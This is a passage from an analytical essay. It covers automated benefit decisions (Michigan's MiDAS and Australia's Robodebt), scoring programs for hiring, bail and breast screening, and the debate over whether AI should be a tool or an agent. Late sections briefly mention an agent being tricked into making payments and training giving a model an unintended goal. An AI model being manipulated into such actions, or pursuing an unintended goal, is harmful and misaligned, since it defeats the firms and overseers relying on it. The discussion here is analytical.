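A missed deadline is poor evidence of fraud. Suppose 5 per cent of the people who get a questionnaire have committed fraud and 80 per cent of them fail to reply, while half of the honest people also fail to reply because they have moved house or no longer check the account. Out of 1,000 people, 40 fraudulent claimants and 475 honest ones then miss the deadline, so only about 8 per cent of the people found guilty by default committed fraud. These numbers are invented, but Michigan's own review found that most of the computer's fraud determinations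 were wrong.

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final results of the review. The fraud determination cases from October 2013 to August 2015 involved 49,910 people, and the agency re-examined the cases that nobody had appealed.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
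|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Earlier counts showed higher error rates. Associated Press (2017) reported a rate of 93 per cent after the agency had reviewed 22,427 cases, and Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a 2016 audit in which only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so the later review is a better guide to the overall error rate.

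A claimant could still owe money after a reversal. In most reversals, the agency concluded that the computer had correctly identified an overpayment but that the claimant had not meant to deceive anyone.

The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and began refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement, which the Michigan Attorney General announced in *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Relatively few people benefited from it. The state's Supreme Court had limited the case to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that this left 8,205 people eligible, and 3,206 of them filed claims.

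### Whether people would have done better

These failures may have happened because the work needed judgement, which governments discovered by removing it. Alternatively, the rules may have been bad, in which case people applying them would have done as much harm.

There is good evidence that the rules were bad. In 2015 the Australian department ran a version of Robodebt in which staff handled the cases by hand, and they too raised debts from employers' figures when recipients didn't respond. A clerk working by hand would have reached the same A$5,200. In Michigan, staff who made fraud findings used the same logic trees (branching lists of questions and outcomes) as the computer, and the Unemployment Insurance Agency later reversed 44 per cent of the findings in which investigators had taken part. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*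 (2017), published midway through that review, attributed 72 per cent of the reversals in cases involving staff to averaged wages.

Still, the 44 per cent error rate for findings that investigators handled is much lower than the 85 per cent rate for the computer's own findings. At the lower rate, about 16,500 fewer of the computer's findings would have needed reversing. The comparison is imperfect because the agency did not assign cases at random and may have sent investigators the ones with stronger evidence of fraud. But we would expect a gap like this if some investigators noticed things that the logic trees left out.

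The displaced caseworkers had handled exceptions differently from one office to another. The Australian officers had mostly been finding out facts. Working out a benefit is rote once the person's earnings for each fortnight are known, but getting that information can mean writing to an employer, waiting, and trying something else if the employer has gone out of business. This work calls for an agent with an assigned goal, but it doesn't seem to require officers to have goals of their own.

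A consulting firm, CSG, advised the Michigan agency to end a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it "too punitive". CSG saw this reluctance as a bias, like the branch manager's fondness for a full warehouse. But the staff's own goals did some good, though mainly for claimants rather than the agency, and the later review suggests that the staff were closer to the truth than the logic trees were. Still, an office that relies on its staff's sense of fairness has to accept whatever that sense is, and the officials who thought girls needed smaller grants were using the same kind of freedom.

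People also slow a bad policy down, and some object to it. At 20,000 files a year, compliance officers under the previous system would have needed about 43 years to pursue Robodebt's 866,857 possible overpayments. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* describes how compliance officer Colleen Taylor raised concerns about averaged income in early 2016, months before the online system went into full use. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government genuinely consult front-line staff when it designs new programmes.

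The people behind Robodebt had goals. Ministers wanted savings, and the commission was struck by how far public servants would go to oblige them. The department also received feedback from its lawyers, its staff and the tribunal, but set it aside. This is hard to reconcile with the view that institutions learn from their results because the people in them have goals. The correction eventually came from outside the department, from recipients who disputed the debts and were willing to go to court.

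The Dutch cases suggest that the other two governments went wrong by relying on data that did not establish the facts their decisions depended on. A speed camera measures the car's speed, which determines the fine. An annual income figure does not show what someone earned in a given fortnight, and an unanswered questionnaire does not show that someone intended to deceive. The Netherlands also changed its law to fit the software, whereas Australia kept a law about fortnightly earnings and programmed its software to apply a different rule. Even so, Dutch administration was not safe in general. Its tax authority wrongly demanded money from tens of thousands of parents, in a childcare benefits scandal that brought down the government in 2021.

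On balance, bad rules explain most of the harm from Robodebt in Australia, while the failure of MiDAS in Michigan owes more to missing judgement, because no simple rule can distinguish a lie from a mistake. Neither case helps much in deciding between the two explanations for why institutions rely on human decision-makers. Fixed rules would fail at open-ended work under either explanation, and neither system contained a general problem-solver. A better test would be a system that could understand a claimant's explanation but could not act on it.

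### Language models and the official's signature

Language models can read such explanations, and public agencies have begun to use these models. Australian governments at every level increasingly use chatbots and models such as ChatGPT, including to deal with the public. In 2024 Nevada's unemployment agency announced plans for a system, built on Google's models, that would read the transcript of an appeal hearing and draft a ruling for a human referee to check before making the decision. Appeals are open-ended because the two sides may dispute why somebody left a job and whether the reason was good enough.

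A firm can let a model act as soon as the firm expects to benefit, but an agency needs legal authority. The judge in the Michigan case noted that federal rules require a civil servant hired on merit to find the facts and determine eligibility for unemployment benefits. Michigan has since prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act permits a fully automatic decision only if another law authorises it and an official would have had no discretion.

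None of these laws depends on how well a particular system performs. The federal rule is older than language models, and Michigan's legislature was reacting to logic trees. So even if a referee in Nevada has to sign every ruling, we can't infer that the model would have decided badly. The availability explanation predicts an identifiable reason of this sort wherever people remain. The German law is harder to interpret, because it draws the line where discretion begins. Legislators may have thought that machines could not exercise discretion well, or that machines should not exercise it however good they became.

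Australia's Robodebt royal commission recommended a common legal framework for automated decisions, not a ban. The framework would include a clear route to review, publication of the rules and algorithms, and a body to audit them. In its response, the government promised to put humans "back at the centre of human services". Publishing the algorithm would have exposed Robodebt's averaging at once, but a language model has no comparable list of rules to publish. An agency that used one could have a more capable system and still find it harder to explain a decision to the person it affects.

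Accountability was weak in Michigan even with people involved. FAST, the company that built the software, argued it had only followed the agency's instructions, and CSG's chief executive said the firm had no power to set policy. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law (Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023). A named official who signs each decision at least gives the claimant someone to question.

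However, an official's signature adds little judgement if the official cannot in practice refuse to sign. CSG had recommended that examiners review the computer's proposals, but an examiner who disagreed with one would have needed a manager's approval, and examiners with hundreds of cases to clear would soon stop objecting.

Models may also lack the ability to gather missing evidence, which better reading and writing would not fix. A model given only the annual income of Robodebt's imaginary worker could at best reply that the figure doesn't settle the question. Somebody would still have to get the payslips, unless the agency let the model write to employers and follow up their answers, which would make it an agent. An agency could find out how much this matters by recording how often officials change a model's draft and why. A better model that only answers questions might replace officials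 who mostly correct the draft's reasoning, but not those who mostly ring the employer.

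## Hiring, bail and breast screening with scoring programs

The software in the benefit offices applied rules that somebody had written. Researchers have also studied programs for hiring, bail and breast screening whose developers derived the rules from past cases, such as which workers stayed in a job or which defendants missed their court dates. Employers, courts and hospitals had long left these decisions to experts because nobody could write down how to make them well. Each program only outputs a score or a recommendation, so it is a non-agentic problem-solver, though a narrow one.

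### A job test and the managers who overruled it

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The typical worker spent the first several weeks in paid training and left after about 99 days, so the firms wanted people who would stay.

The employers bought an online test that asked about technical skills, personality and how applicants would handle situations at work. The company that sold it had compared earlier applicants' answers with their later performance, and used the most predictive questions to rate new applicants green, yellow or red. Hiring managers had the CV and interview as well as the rating, which they could ignore.

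The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it while allowing for differences between locations and hiring dates. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25 per cent longer. An earlier study of a retail chain, by Autor and Scarborough, found a gain of about 12 per cent. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) notes that the chain's test did not reduce the share of hires from minorities.

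Firms then had to decide how much freedom to leave their managers, who might know something the test had missed or might be biased, like the manager of the half-empty warehouse. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for each better-rated applicant a manager passed over when making a hire. Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. Hiring the yellow over the three remaining greens counts as three exceptions. The manager could have made as many as 19, by hiring both reds and a yellow, so the exception rate is 3/19, or 16 per cent. The actual average was 22 per cent.

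Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations ended up with worse workers, when they should have ended up with better ones if they overruled the test only when they knew better. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time than those hired by other managers at the same location from similar applicants. Applicants who were passed over but got a job there later allow a more direct check. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them. They also stayed 4 per cent longer than yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance.

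At the six firms that recorded output per hour, it was no higher for managers who made more exceptions, which is evidence against the idea that they were sacrificing length of service for better work. A bigger worry is that the data show who took a job but not who turned one down, so some managers may have hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had refused. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

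It is harder to say whether the managers' own goals caused the damage. Hoffman and colleagues treat favouritism and honest mistakes as the same kind of bias, because both lead to the same hires. These managers also didn't generally supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to find out that their hunches were wrong. A defender of the necessity explanation could say the study shows what happens when goal-directed people get no feedback. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

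### New York judges and a risk score

After an arrest in New York City, a judge may have to decide whether to release the defendant until the trial. The decision depends on predicting whether the defendant would fail to come back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program on past cases to predict this, and simulated what would have happened if the city had followed the program's predictions.

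Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. It is risky to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, because the judge may have jailed them for something that happened in the courtroom and isn't in the data.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges are more lenient than others. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge with a similar group releases 80, and 15 miss court. The program then picks ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90. If six of those ten were among the people who missed court, that leaves 80 released defendants and 12 absences, compared with the strict judge's 15. No outcome is missing, because the lenient judge released all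 90. This method doesn't work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, their review of the field.

In the simulations, the program could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. "Crime" mostly means failing to appear in court, though violent crime fell too. Racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

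Part of the program's advantage was consistency. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, not just the next most risky. Judges also paid too much attention to the current charge, and tended to release high-risk defendants whose latest offence was minor. A second program, trained only to imitate the judges, did better than they did, presumably because it copied their usual decisions and left out the variation from case to case.

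### What later bail studies found

The judges may have been pursuing a different aim, and doing it well. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) tested this on the same data in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. They asked whether a judge's decisions could be explained by any aim that depended only on a few recorded facts, such as the defendant's age and race, while allowing the judge any amount of private information about the risk. For at least 20 per cent of the 25 busiest judges, no such aim existed. The other judges' decisions may or may not have been sensible. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a related analysis by Rambachan makes a clear case for using an algorithm where judges make these mistakes, but whether it should replace all their decisions depends on how one weighs missed court dates against time in jail.

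Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a city where judges saw a risk score and could overrule it. They compared each judge with the score at the same release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look less accurate. Ninety per cent of judges did worse when they overruled the score than it would have done, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than chance. On average, overruling raised the share of defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

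The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat both the score and a program trained to predict their own decisions from the recorded data, which suggests they used relevant information that the data left out. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, addiction and finances, while the less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. So discretion can improve on a score, but few judges in this city used it well.

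The first randomised trial was less favourable to scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports results from Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random, the court received the Public Safety Assessment, which assesses risk using the defendant's age and criminal history. Receiving it did not make the court's bail decisions more accurate, and following it automatically would have made them worse, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble without it.

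This doesn't directly contradict the New York result, because the Wisconsin assessment is a simple points system, while Kleinberg and colleagues trained a much more flexible program on the city's own cases. The Wisconsin advice also depends on a separate local formula, which turns the scores into a recommendation based on the county's resources and how much misbehaviour it will tolerate. In the cases where the judge didn't see the advice, following it would have meant cash bail 36 per cent of the time, while the judge required it 25 per cent of the time. Some of the extra errors may therefore come from a strict formula, and would remain even if the scores were perfect.

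In Utah, the disagreement was reversed. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same assessment, with a Utah formula, would have released 66 per cent of defendants without cash bail, while judges who hadn't seen it released 18 per cent. Comparing the two states can't show whether the judges or the assessment was right, but it does show how much of a bail decision depends on things other than the prediction.

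Some of this evidence reflects judges' own goals. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that advice to be lenient made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that advice changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge who releases someone on a program's advice may expect less blame if the release goes wrong.

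### Reading mammograms in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every scan in Sweden's breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women that compared this with a system in which a program scored the scans first. Scans with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist and those with a high score went to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The program also gave the radiologists information to help them read the scans.

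Screening with the program caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings. For every 1,000 women, screening with the program found 6.4 cancers and missed 1.55, while standard screening found about 5.0 and missed 1.76. In both groups, about 1.5 per cent of women without cancer had false alarms.

About two thirds of the improvement in the percentage comes from finding more cancers, and the rest from missing fewer. This matters because screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm. The 12 per cent fall in interval cancers could have been chance, although the trial did establish that the new system was not meaningfully worse on this measure. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the benefit is probably real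 because most of the additional cancers were small but invasive.

Earlier results from the trial also showed a 44 per cent reduction in radiologists' screen-reading workload. If every scan used to need two readings and seven out of eight now need only one, radiologists do seven fewer readings in every sixteen, or about 44 per cent fewer.

Because at least one radiologist still read every scan, the trial doesn't show how the program would have done alone. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* comes closer, using 13,896 old examinations. With the threshold set to produce as many false alarms as the first radiologist, a program caught 68.3 per cent of cancers and the radiologist caught 68.6 per cent. The comparison may slightly favour the radiologist, because cancers that a radiologist spotted were more likely to be diagnosed and counted. But a program that matches one radiologist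 on old scans still has to be shown to work in a clinic, where somebody has to decide what to do about a blurred image or a woman who has found a lump.

### Separating prediction from the decision

In all three examples, the programs took over only the prediction from a person who had also been judging how much different mistakes mattered and acting on the result.

| Work | What the program predicts | What people still decide | Main options |
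|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | How well an applicant will do | What counts as a good worker | Hire or reject |
| Bail | Whether a defendant will miss court or reoffend | How to weigh that risk against jailing someone | Release, cash bail or jail |
| Breast screening | Whether a scan shows cancer | How many false alarms are acceptable | Recall for tests or not |

Suppose one county considers a missed court date four times as bad as jailing somebody until trial, and another considers it twice as bad. If jail always prevents the absence, the first county should jail anyone whose risk of missing court is above 25 per cent, and the second anyone whose risk is above 50 per cent. A defendant with a 40 per cent risk would go to jail in the first county but go home in the second. Both counties can use the same program, and a more accurate one would not settle their disagreement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi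 likewise call the choice of threshold normative, meaning that it depends on values.

This supports the premise that an institution can't employ one of a person's abilities without the rest of the person. A court that wanted a judge's ability to predict used to get the judge's worries about re-election too. Now it could get the prediction from a program instead, and in New York and the mid-Atlantic city that prediction would probably have been better than the judge's.

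These examples challenge the necessity explanation more than payroll did. That explanation assumes that when nobody can write down the steps for solving a problem, the solver has to find them along the way. Nobody can write down the steps for recognising a tumour, but a program can learn to recognise tumours from old scans before it sees a new patient. It still needs feedback to learn, but developers can supply that in advance by giving it thousands of cases with known results. Some tasks therefore don't need an agent even though nobody can write instructions for them.

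### Why this stops short of open-ended work

Training of this kind works only if somebody can define success, and an open-ended problem often has no agreed test of it. In these studies, people had fixed the test beforehand. For bail, it was whether the defendant came back to court. A firm that uses a job test built to predict how long workers stay won't learn from the test that it should have been looking for people who could train others.

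The test can also go out of date. New York substantially changed its bail law in 2019, after the period Kleinberg and colleagues studied, and Rambachan and Ludwig say it remains to be seen how far the findings apply under the new rules. A program trained on the old cases would keep producing scores. Somebody would have to notice that the situation had changed, because the scoring programs in these studies had no means of doing so.

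The short list of options helped the programs as well. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, not whether intervening would help. Two defendants might both have a 40 per cent chance of arrest for a new crime if released without bail, but bail might cut one person's risk to 10 per cent and leave the other's unchanged, or even raise it. In principle a program could also estimate the effect of each option, and Imai and colleagues set out a framework for evaluating such scores, but the program could only compare options that somebody had listed. The more accurate judges in the mid-Atlantic city were much more likely to require addiction treatment or mental health counselling, which deal with the reasons a person might get into trouble again. Thinking of such a response, and later checking whether it worked, is closer to open-ended work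 than choosing between jail and release.

The data may leave out things that judges are right to care about. Sentencing judges have to consider punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of another offence, so a sentence that looks like a bad prediction may be a reasonable decision. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by studying bail decisions, where the law gives judges a narrower task. For the same reason, their result is a poor guide to judges' other decisions.

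None of the institutions in these studies handed over the whole decision. Managers still hired, judges still set bail and radiologists still read scans. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on real bail and sentencing decisions, partly because judges so often overrule them. Defenders of the availability explanation can attribute this to law and habit, and the evidence that most overruling makes predictions worse gives the explanation some support. But the explanation predicts that institutions would replace people with systems that only answer questions, and these institutions used such systems alongside people instead.

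The three cases are therefore moderate evidence for the availability explanation. They are stronger evidence than automated payroll, because experts had seemed necessary, but much weaker than a clear case of open-ended work would be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, similarly finds the strongest evidence of benefit in perception tasks such as breast screening, and treats the open-ended reasoning behind diagnosis and treatment plans separately.

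In an experiment described in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian, 2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer, and that the people hired were no less productive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) adds that 18 per cent more of the AI-interviewed applicants started the job and stayed at least a month, but notes that the experiment covered only one firm and one type of job.

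Here an AI agent interviewed the applicants, and people then judged them. The firm used an agent with an assigned goal because an interviewer has to listen to each answer and choose the next question, which a scoring program can't do. This fits the necessity explanation only loosely, since the experiment compared the agent with human interviewers and not with a fixed list of questions.

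## Language models that could have been used only to answer questions

The scoring programs each answered one question, such as whether a defendant would come back to court. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, would attempt to answer almost any typed question. Institutions could now get general problem-solving from something other than a person, and they could use it only to answer questions while their staff did the acting.

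The two explanations disagree about whether firms could use language models only to answer questions. A move to agents supports the necessity explanation only if firms make it because their problems require agents, not because it lowers their wage bill.

### Office work before and after language models

Firms had been automating office work for years with software that follows a script. In robotic process automation, a program operates other programs as a clerk would, for instance by opening an emailed invoice, copying the total into the accounts and scheduling the payment. This works as long as every invoice looks the way the script's author expected. If a supplier moves the total to another corner of the page, or writes "less the two broken chairs, as agreed by phone", a person has to process the invoice.

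Exceptions take up a disproportionate share of working time. Suppose an office gets 1,000 invoices a month, and a clerk spends two minutes on each of the 900 ordinary ones and twenty minutes on each of the 100 odd ones. The ordinary invoices take 1,800 minutes and the odd ones 2,000. A script that handles every ordinary invoice perfectly would process 90 per cent of the invoices but do only 47 per cent of the work.

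A language model can read the note about the chairs, and a firm can use that ability in three ways. Getting an insurer to approve a patient's treatment illustrates them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives this job as an example of office work that firms have started to automate.

A clinic could use a language model only to answer questions. A clerk pastes in the patient's notes and the insurer's policy and asks whether a knee scan qualifies. The clerk then fills in the form, sends it to the insurer and follows up for a reply.

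The clinic could instead build a fixed workflow, a program that calls the model at set points in a sequence a developer has chosen. Pan and colleagues describe a system that always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. A workflow can include branches and retries, as the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, but the model does not control the overall sequence. Such a workflow resembles the Westinghouse order computer, except that it can interpret text much better at each step.

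The clinic could instead tell the model to get the scan approved, give it access to the records and to email, and let it choose the steps. The usual design is a loop called ReAct, in which the model reasons about what to do, does it, reads the result and repeats. If the insurer replies that an X-ray report is missing, the model can search for the report, write to the radiology department and resubmit the form, even though nobody listed those steps beforehand.

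Only the last arrangement makes the model an agent in the sense used so far. The software industry uses the word more loosely, and Pan and colleagues count many fixed workflows as agents.

### Karnofsky's proposal to build tools

A decade before ChatGPT, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI that only answers questions. The proposal, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was part of a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied the dangers of AI. Karnofsky thought the institute simply assumed that a very capable AI would be an agent. Google Maps, for example, considers and scores many routes and plans far better than a person can, but it only displays the best route and doesn't drive the car.

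Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two short programs. Both first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool explains the calculation to a person. A programmer who can write the calculation separately from whatever follows it can always leave out the part that acts. Nearly all software could already run as a tool, so Karnofsky thought people should, by default, picture a future general AI as a tool too.

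One objection was that a powerful AI would come from a program that rewrites itself, and that such a program would have to be an agent. Karnofsky replied that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Another objection was that a tool may need more data, and collecting data is an action. He replied that the tool can request the data it needs and explain why, and that people can stop reviewing particular kinds of request once experience shows that they are harmless.

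The reply about data is a partial concession, because a tool that may collect certain data without asking has become an agent with a very small job. Karnofsky expected that job to grow as people came to trust the tool. A tool might also recommend building an agent, as Armstrong and Veedrac argued. But neither point shows that people have to let the tool act to get good answers from it.

### The economic case for agents

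The writer Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents because they would be less economically valuable and less intelligent. They would be less valuable because an answer is only a substitute for the result people want. Someone who asks for directions, for example, would rather arrive without having to drive.

Agents also remove the delay of waiting for a person. Speeding up one part of a job can save at most the time that part took, which engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a clerk spends an hour on an insurance request for a scan, half of it working out whether the scan qualifies and half finding and sending documents. A model that answers instantly cuts the hour to 30 minutes, and better answers can't cut it further. An agent can also do some of the work of finding and sending the documents.

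Gwern's example of a person becoming a hindrance is "advanced chess", in which people play with a program's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of the human partner's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

This is good evidence against letting people overrule a better player, much like the evidence about hiring managers and judges. It is weaker evidence for agents, because a partner who always played the program's first suggestion without misclicking would have done as well as a program that moved its own pieces, although more slowly.

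A related argument is that people will want AI that pursues their goals efficiently. This shows only that the person and the AI together should pursue the goal. For example, a manager might decide each morning what the model should work on, and the model might never plan beyond the end of the day. But as models become better planners than managers, managers have more reason to hand over the longer plans too. Even so, a system with even a small chance of causing a disaster is less efficient than it looks, so a firm that took the risk seriously might accept some delay.

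### Whether an agent can always match a tool

Gwern argues that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose what to look at next. Suppose an error has crept into a company's accounts, and the company has 1,000 daily backups. Checking a backup shows whether the error was already there. Someone who checks the middle backup, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on, finds the day of the error in at most ten checks. Someone who has to choose all the backups before seeing any results must check 999 to be certain.

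The example shows how valuable feedback can be, but using feedback this way doesn't require an agent. A clerk could ask a tool that only answers questions which backup to check next, ten times in a row, and find the error just as surely. Many of Gwern's other examples take place inside a computation, such as giving more weight to one part of an input than to another. A system can do that and still only return an answer.

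Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose only to answer. The best strategy open to an agent is therefore at least as good as the best one open to a tool, and it is better where acting helps.

The mathematics is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Gwern adds two conditions for real systems. The agent must have enough data to learn when not to act, and it must be in use long enough to make up for its early mistakes.

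Suppose acting gains one unit in nine cases out of ten and loses 20 in the tenth, and the agent must suffer two of these losses before it can recognise such cases and leave them alone. Over N cases it gains 0.9N and loses 40, so it breaks even after about 45 cases. An office that handles a hundred cases a week should let the agent learn, but one that handles ten a year would need more than four years to break even and should probably keep the tool.

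The proof also assumes that the freedom to act has no drawbacks until the agent uses it. But a firm that gives a program access to its bank account has to guard against someone tricking the program into making a payment, even if the program would never have made one otherwise. The firm can therefore be better off with a tool that only answers questions, for the same reason that it doesn't give every employee a company credit card.

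### Long tasks

Another argument for expecting agents is that finishing long tasks and wanting things are nearly the same ability. A complete plan for a year-long project is as impractical as MacLeod's complete contract, so whoever finishes the project has to work around obstacles while pursuing the same goal. Something that does this reliably behaves as if it wants the outcome, regardless of how it works internally. On this view, early language models showed little sign of wanting anything for the same reason they were bad at long projects, and models that can handle longer projects will behave more as if they want things.

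This is a stronger form of the necessity explanation. The obvious objection is that the project could be split up. Every Monday, someone could give the model a file of everything that has happened and ask what to do next. The project might then stay on course for a year even though the model began each week with no memory and no lasting aim.

A defender can correctly reply that the whole arrangement, including the file and the weekly question, still pursues the target. But this comes close to making the claim true by definition, since anything that finishes a long project would count as wanting to finish it. It also matters whether the goal is in the question or in the model. Somebody can change a goal in the question by asking a different question next Monday, but if training has put the goal inside the model, changing the question may not change what the model pursues.

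Some people who make this argument share Hadfield and Koh's worry that training may give a model an unintended goal. Evolution similarly gave people a desire for sex rather than for descendants, and people then invented contraception. But long tasks don't require an unintended goal, because an assigned goal would keep a project on course just as well.

### Drexler's case for services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people had overestimated the demand for a single, general-purpose agent. People value the services that AI can provide, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. New services would come from AI systems that design, test and improve other systems. A general agent would have to do all of this internally, so combining the functions in one system would hide the complexity without reducing it.

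People already divide medical research among laboratories, funders, reviewers, regulators, physicians and patients, even though a goal such as curing cancer sounds like a job for one very powerful agent. Drexler suggested automating the tasks involved one at a time and keeping human oversight where law and ethics require it. He found it hard to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as a single task for one system to learn.

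Drexler made an exception for fast decisions in missile defence and financial trading, but he expected people to keep making the strategic decisions, because systems that "can make excellent decisions" can also "suggest excellent options". A long-term strategy can still include a fast response, as in the United States' nuclear strategy, which has been revised over decades but provides for immediate retaliation.

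This is a good answer to much of the economic argument, because the slowdown under Amdahl's law depends on how often the process has to wait for a person. Someone who approves every trade slows trading enormously, but someone who spends a day choosing a plan that then runs for a year takes up less than 0.3 per cent of the time. The answer is weaker if the plan keeps failing and has to be replaced.

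Drexler did not think services would prevent dangerous agents. Good enough services would make such agents easier to build, and he thought somebody probably would build them unless actively stopped. Services connected to each other might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

Critics later pointed out that the 2019 report had overlooked general-purpose models. Drexler had asked why anyone would expect a large advantage from training one system on very different tasks, when skills transferred poorly even between similar games. But training a language model on an enormous range of text turned out to help with translation, programming and reading insurance policies all at once. A general model can also cost less. Suppose a firm wants to automate 1,000 tasks. Building a separate system for each task at $10 million would cost $10 billion, while building a general model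 for $1 billion and adapting it to each task for $100,000 would cost $1.1 billion.

The criticism is right about how developers would come to build AI services, but a general model doesn't have to be an agent, since it can answer many kinds of question without acting on any of them. It does, however, make agents much easier to build. Drexler could argue in 2019 that a general agent would need a conceptual breakthrough. With a capable language model, a developer needs only some tools for the model to use and a loop that feeds the results back to it. That removes much of Langlois's reason for expecting machines to stay specialised.

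In *The Resource Frame* (2026), Drexler treats intelligence as a general resource that people can direct into roles that organisations already separate, from planning to feedback. He argues that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof because they make a universal claim, that every sufficiently capable AI will become a dangerous autonomous agent, which one workable alternative would refute.

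The necessity explanation is also a universal claim, so one clear case of open-ended work done without goal-directed components would refute it. The economic argument is harder to refute because agents could take over most offices without ever being necessary, as long as they were usually cheaper.

### What firms had built by 2025

Chai and Railton cite a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI in which 99 per cent were exploring or developing agents. Far fewer firms seem to have given the models much freedom.

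Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They focused on the 86 responses about systems that already had real users, at least in a pilot. Sixteen of the 20 teams had built fixed workflows, often by adapting a procedure the business already followed. Only one team let the model explore freely, and it did so in a sealed test environment where the model's work had to pass automatic checks. In the survey, 68 per cent of systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five.

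The teams said they had deliberately limited the systems because they could not yet rely on them. Some systems could read data but not change it, and others proposed an action for an engineer to approve. Programmers can run tests to see whether a model's code works, but an insurance system may get no feedback until a patient's approval is late or somebody loses money, so experts have to check its output. Among those who described how they evaluated their systems, 74 per cent relied on people.

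Pan and colleagues warn that their figures are not estimates of how common each design is, because many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks and the study sought out successful systems. Models have also improved much since 2025, so firms may have loosened the limits. Still, the results show that when careful developers had a choice about how to use general problem-solvers, most let the model exercise judgement within a step but kept control of the order of the steps.

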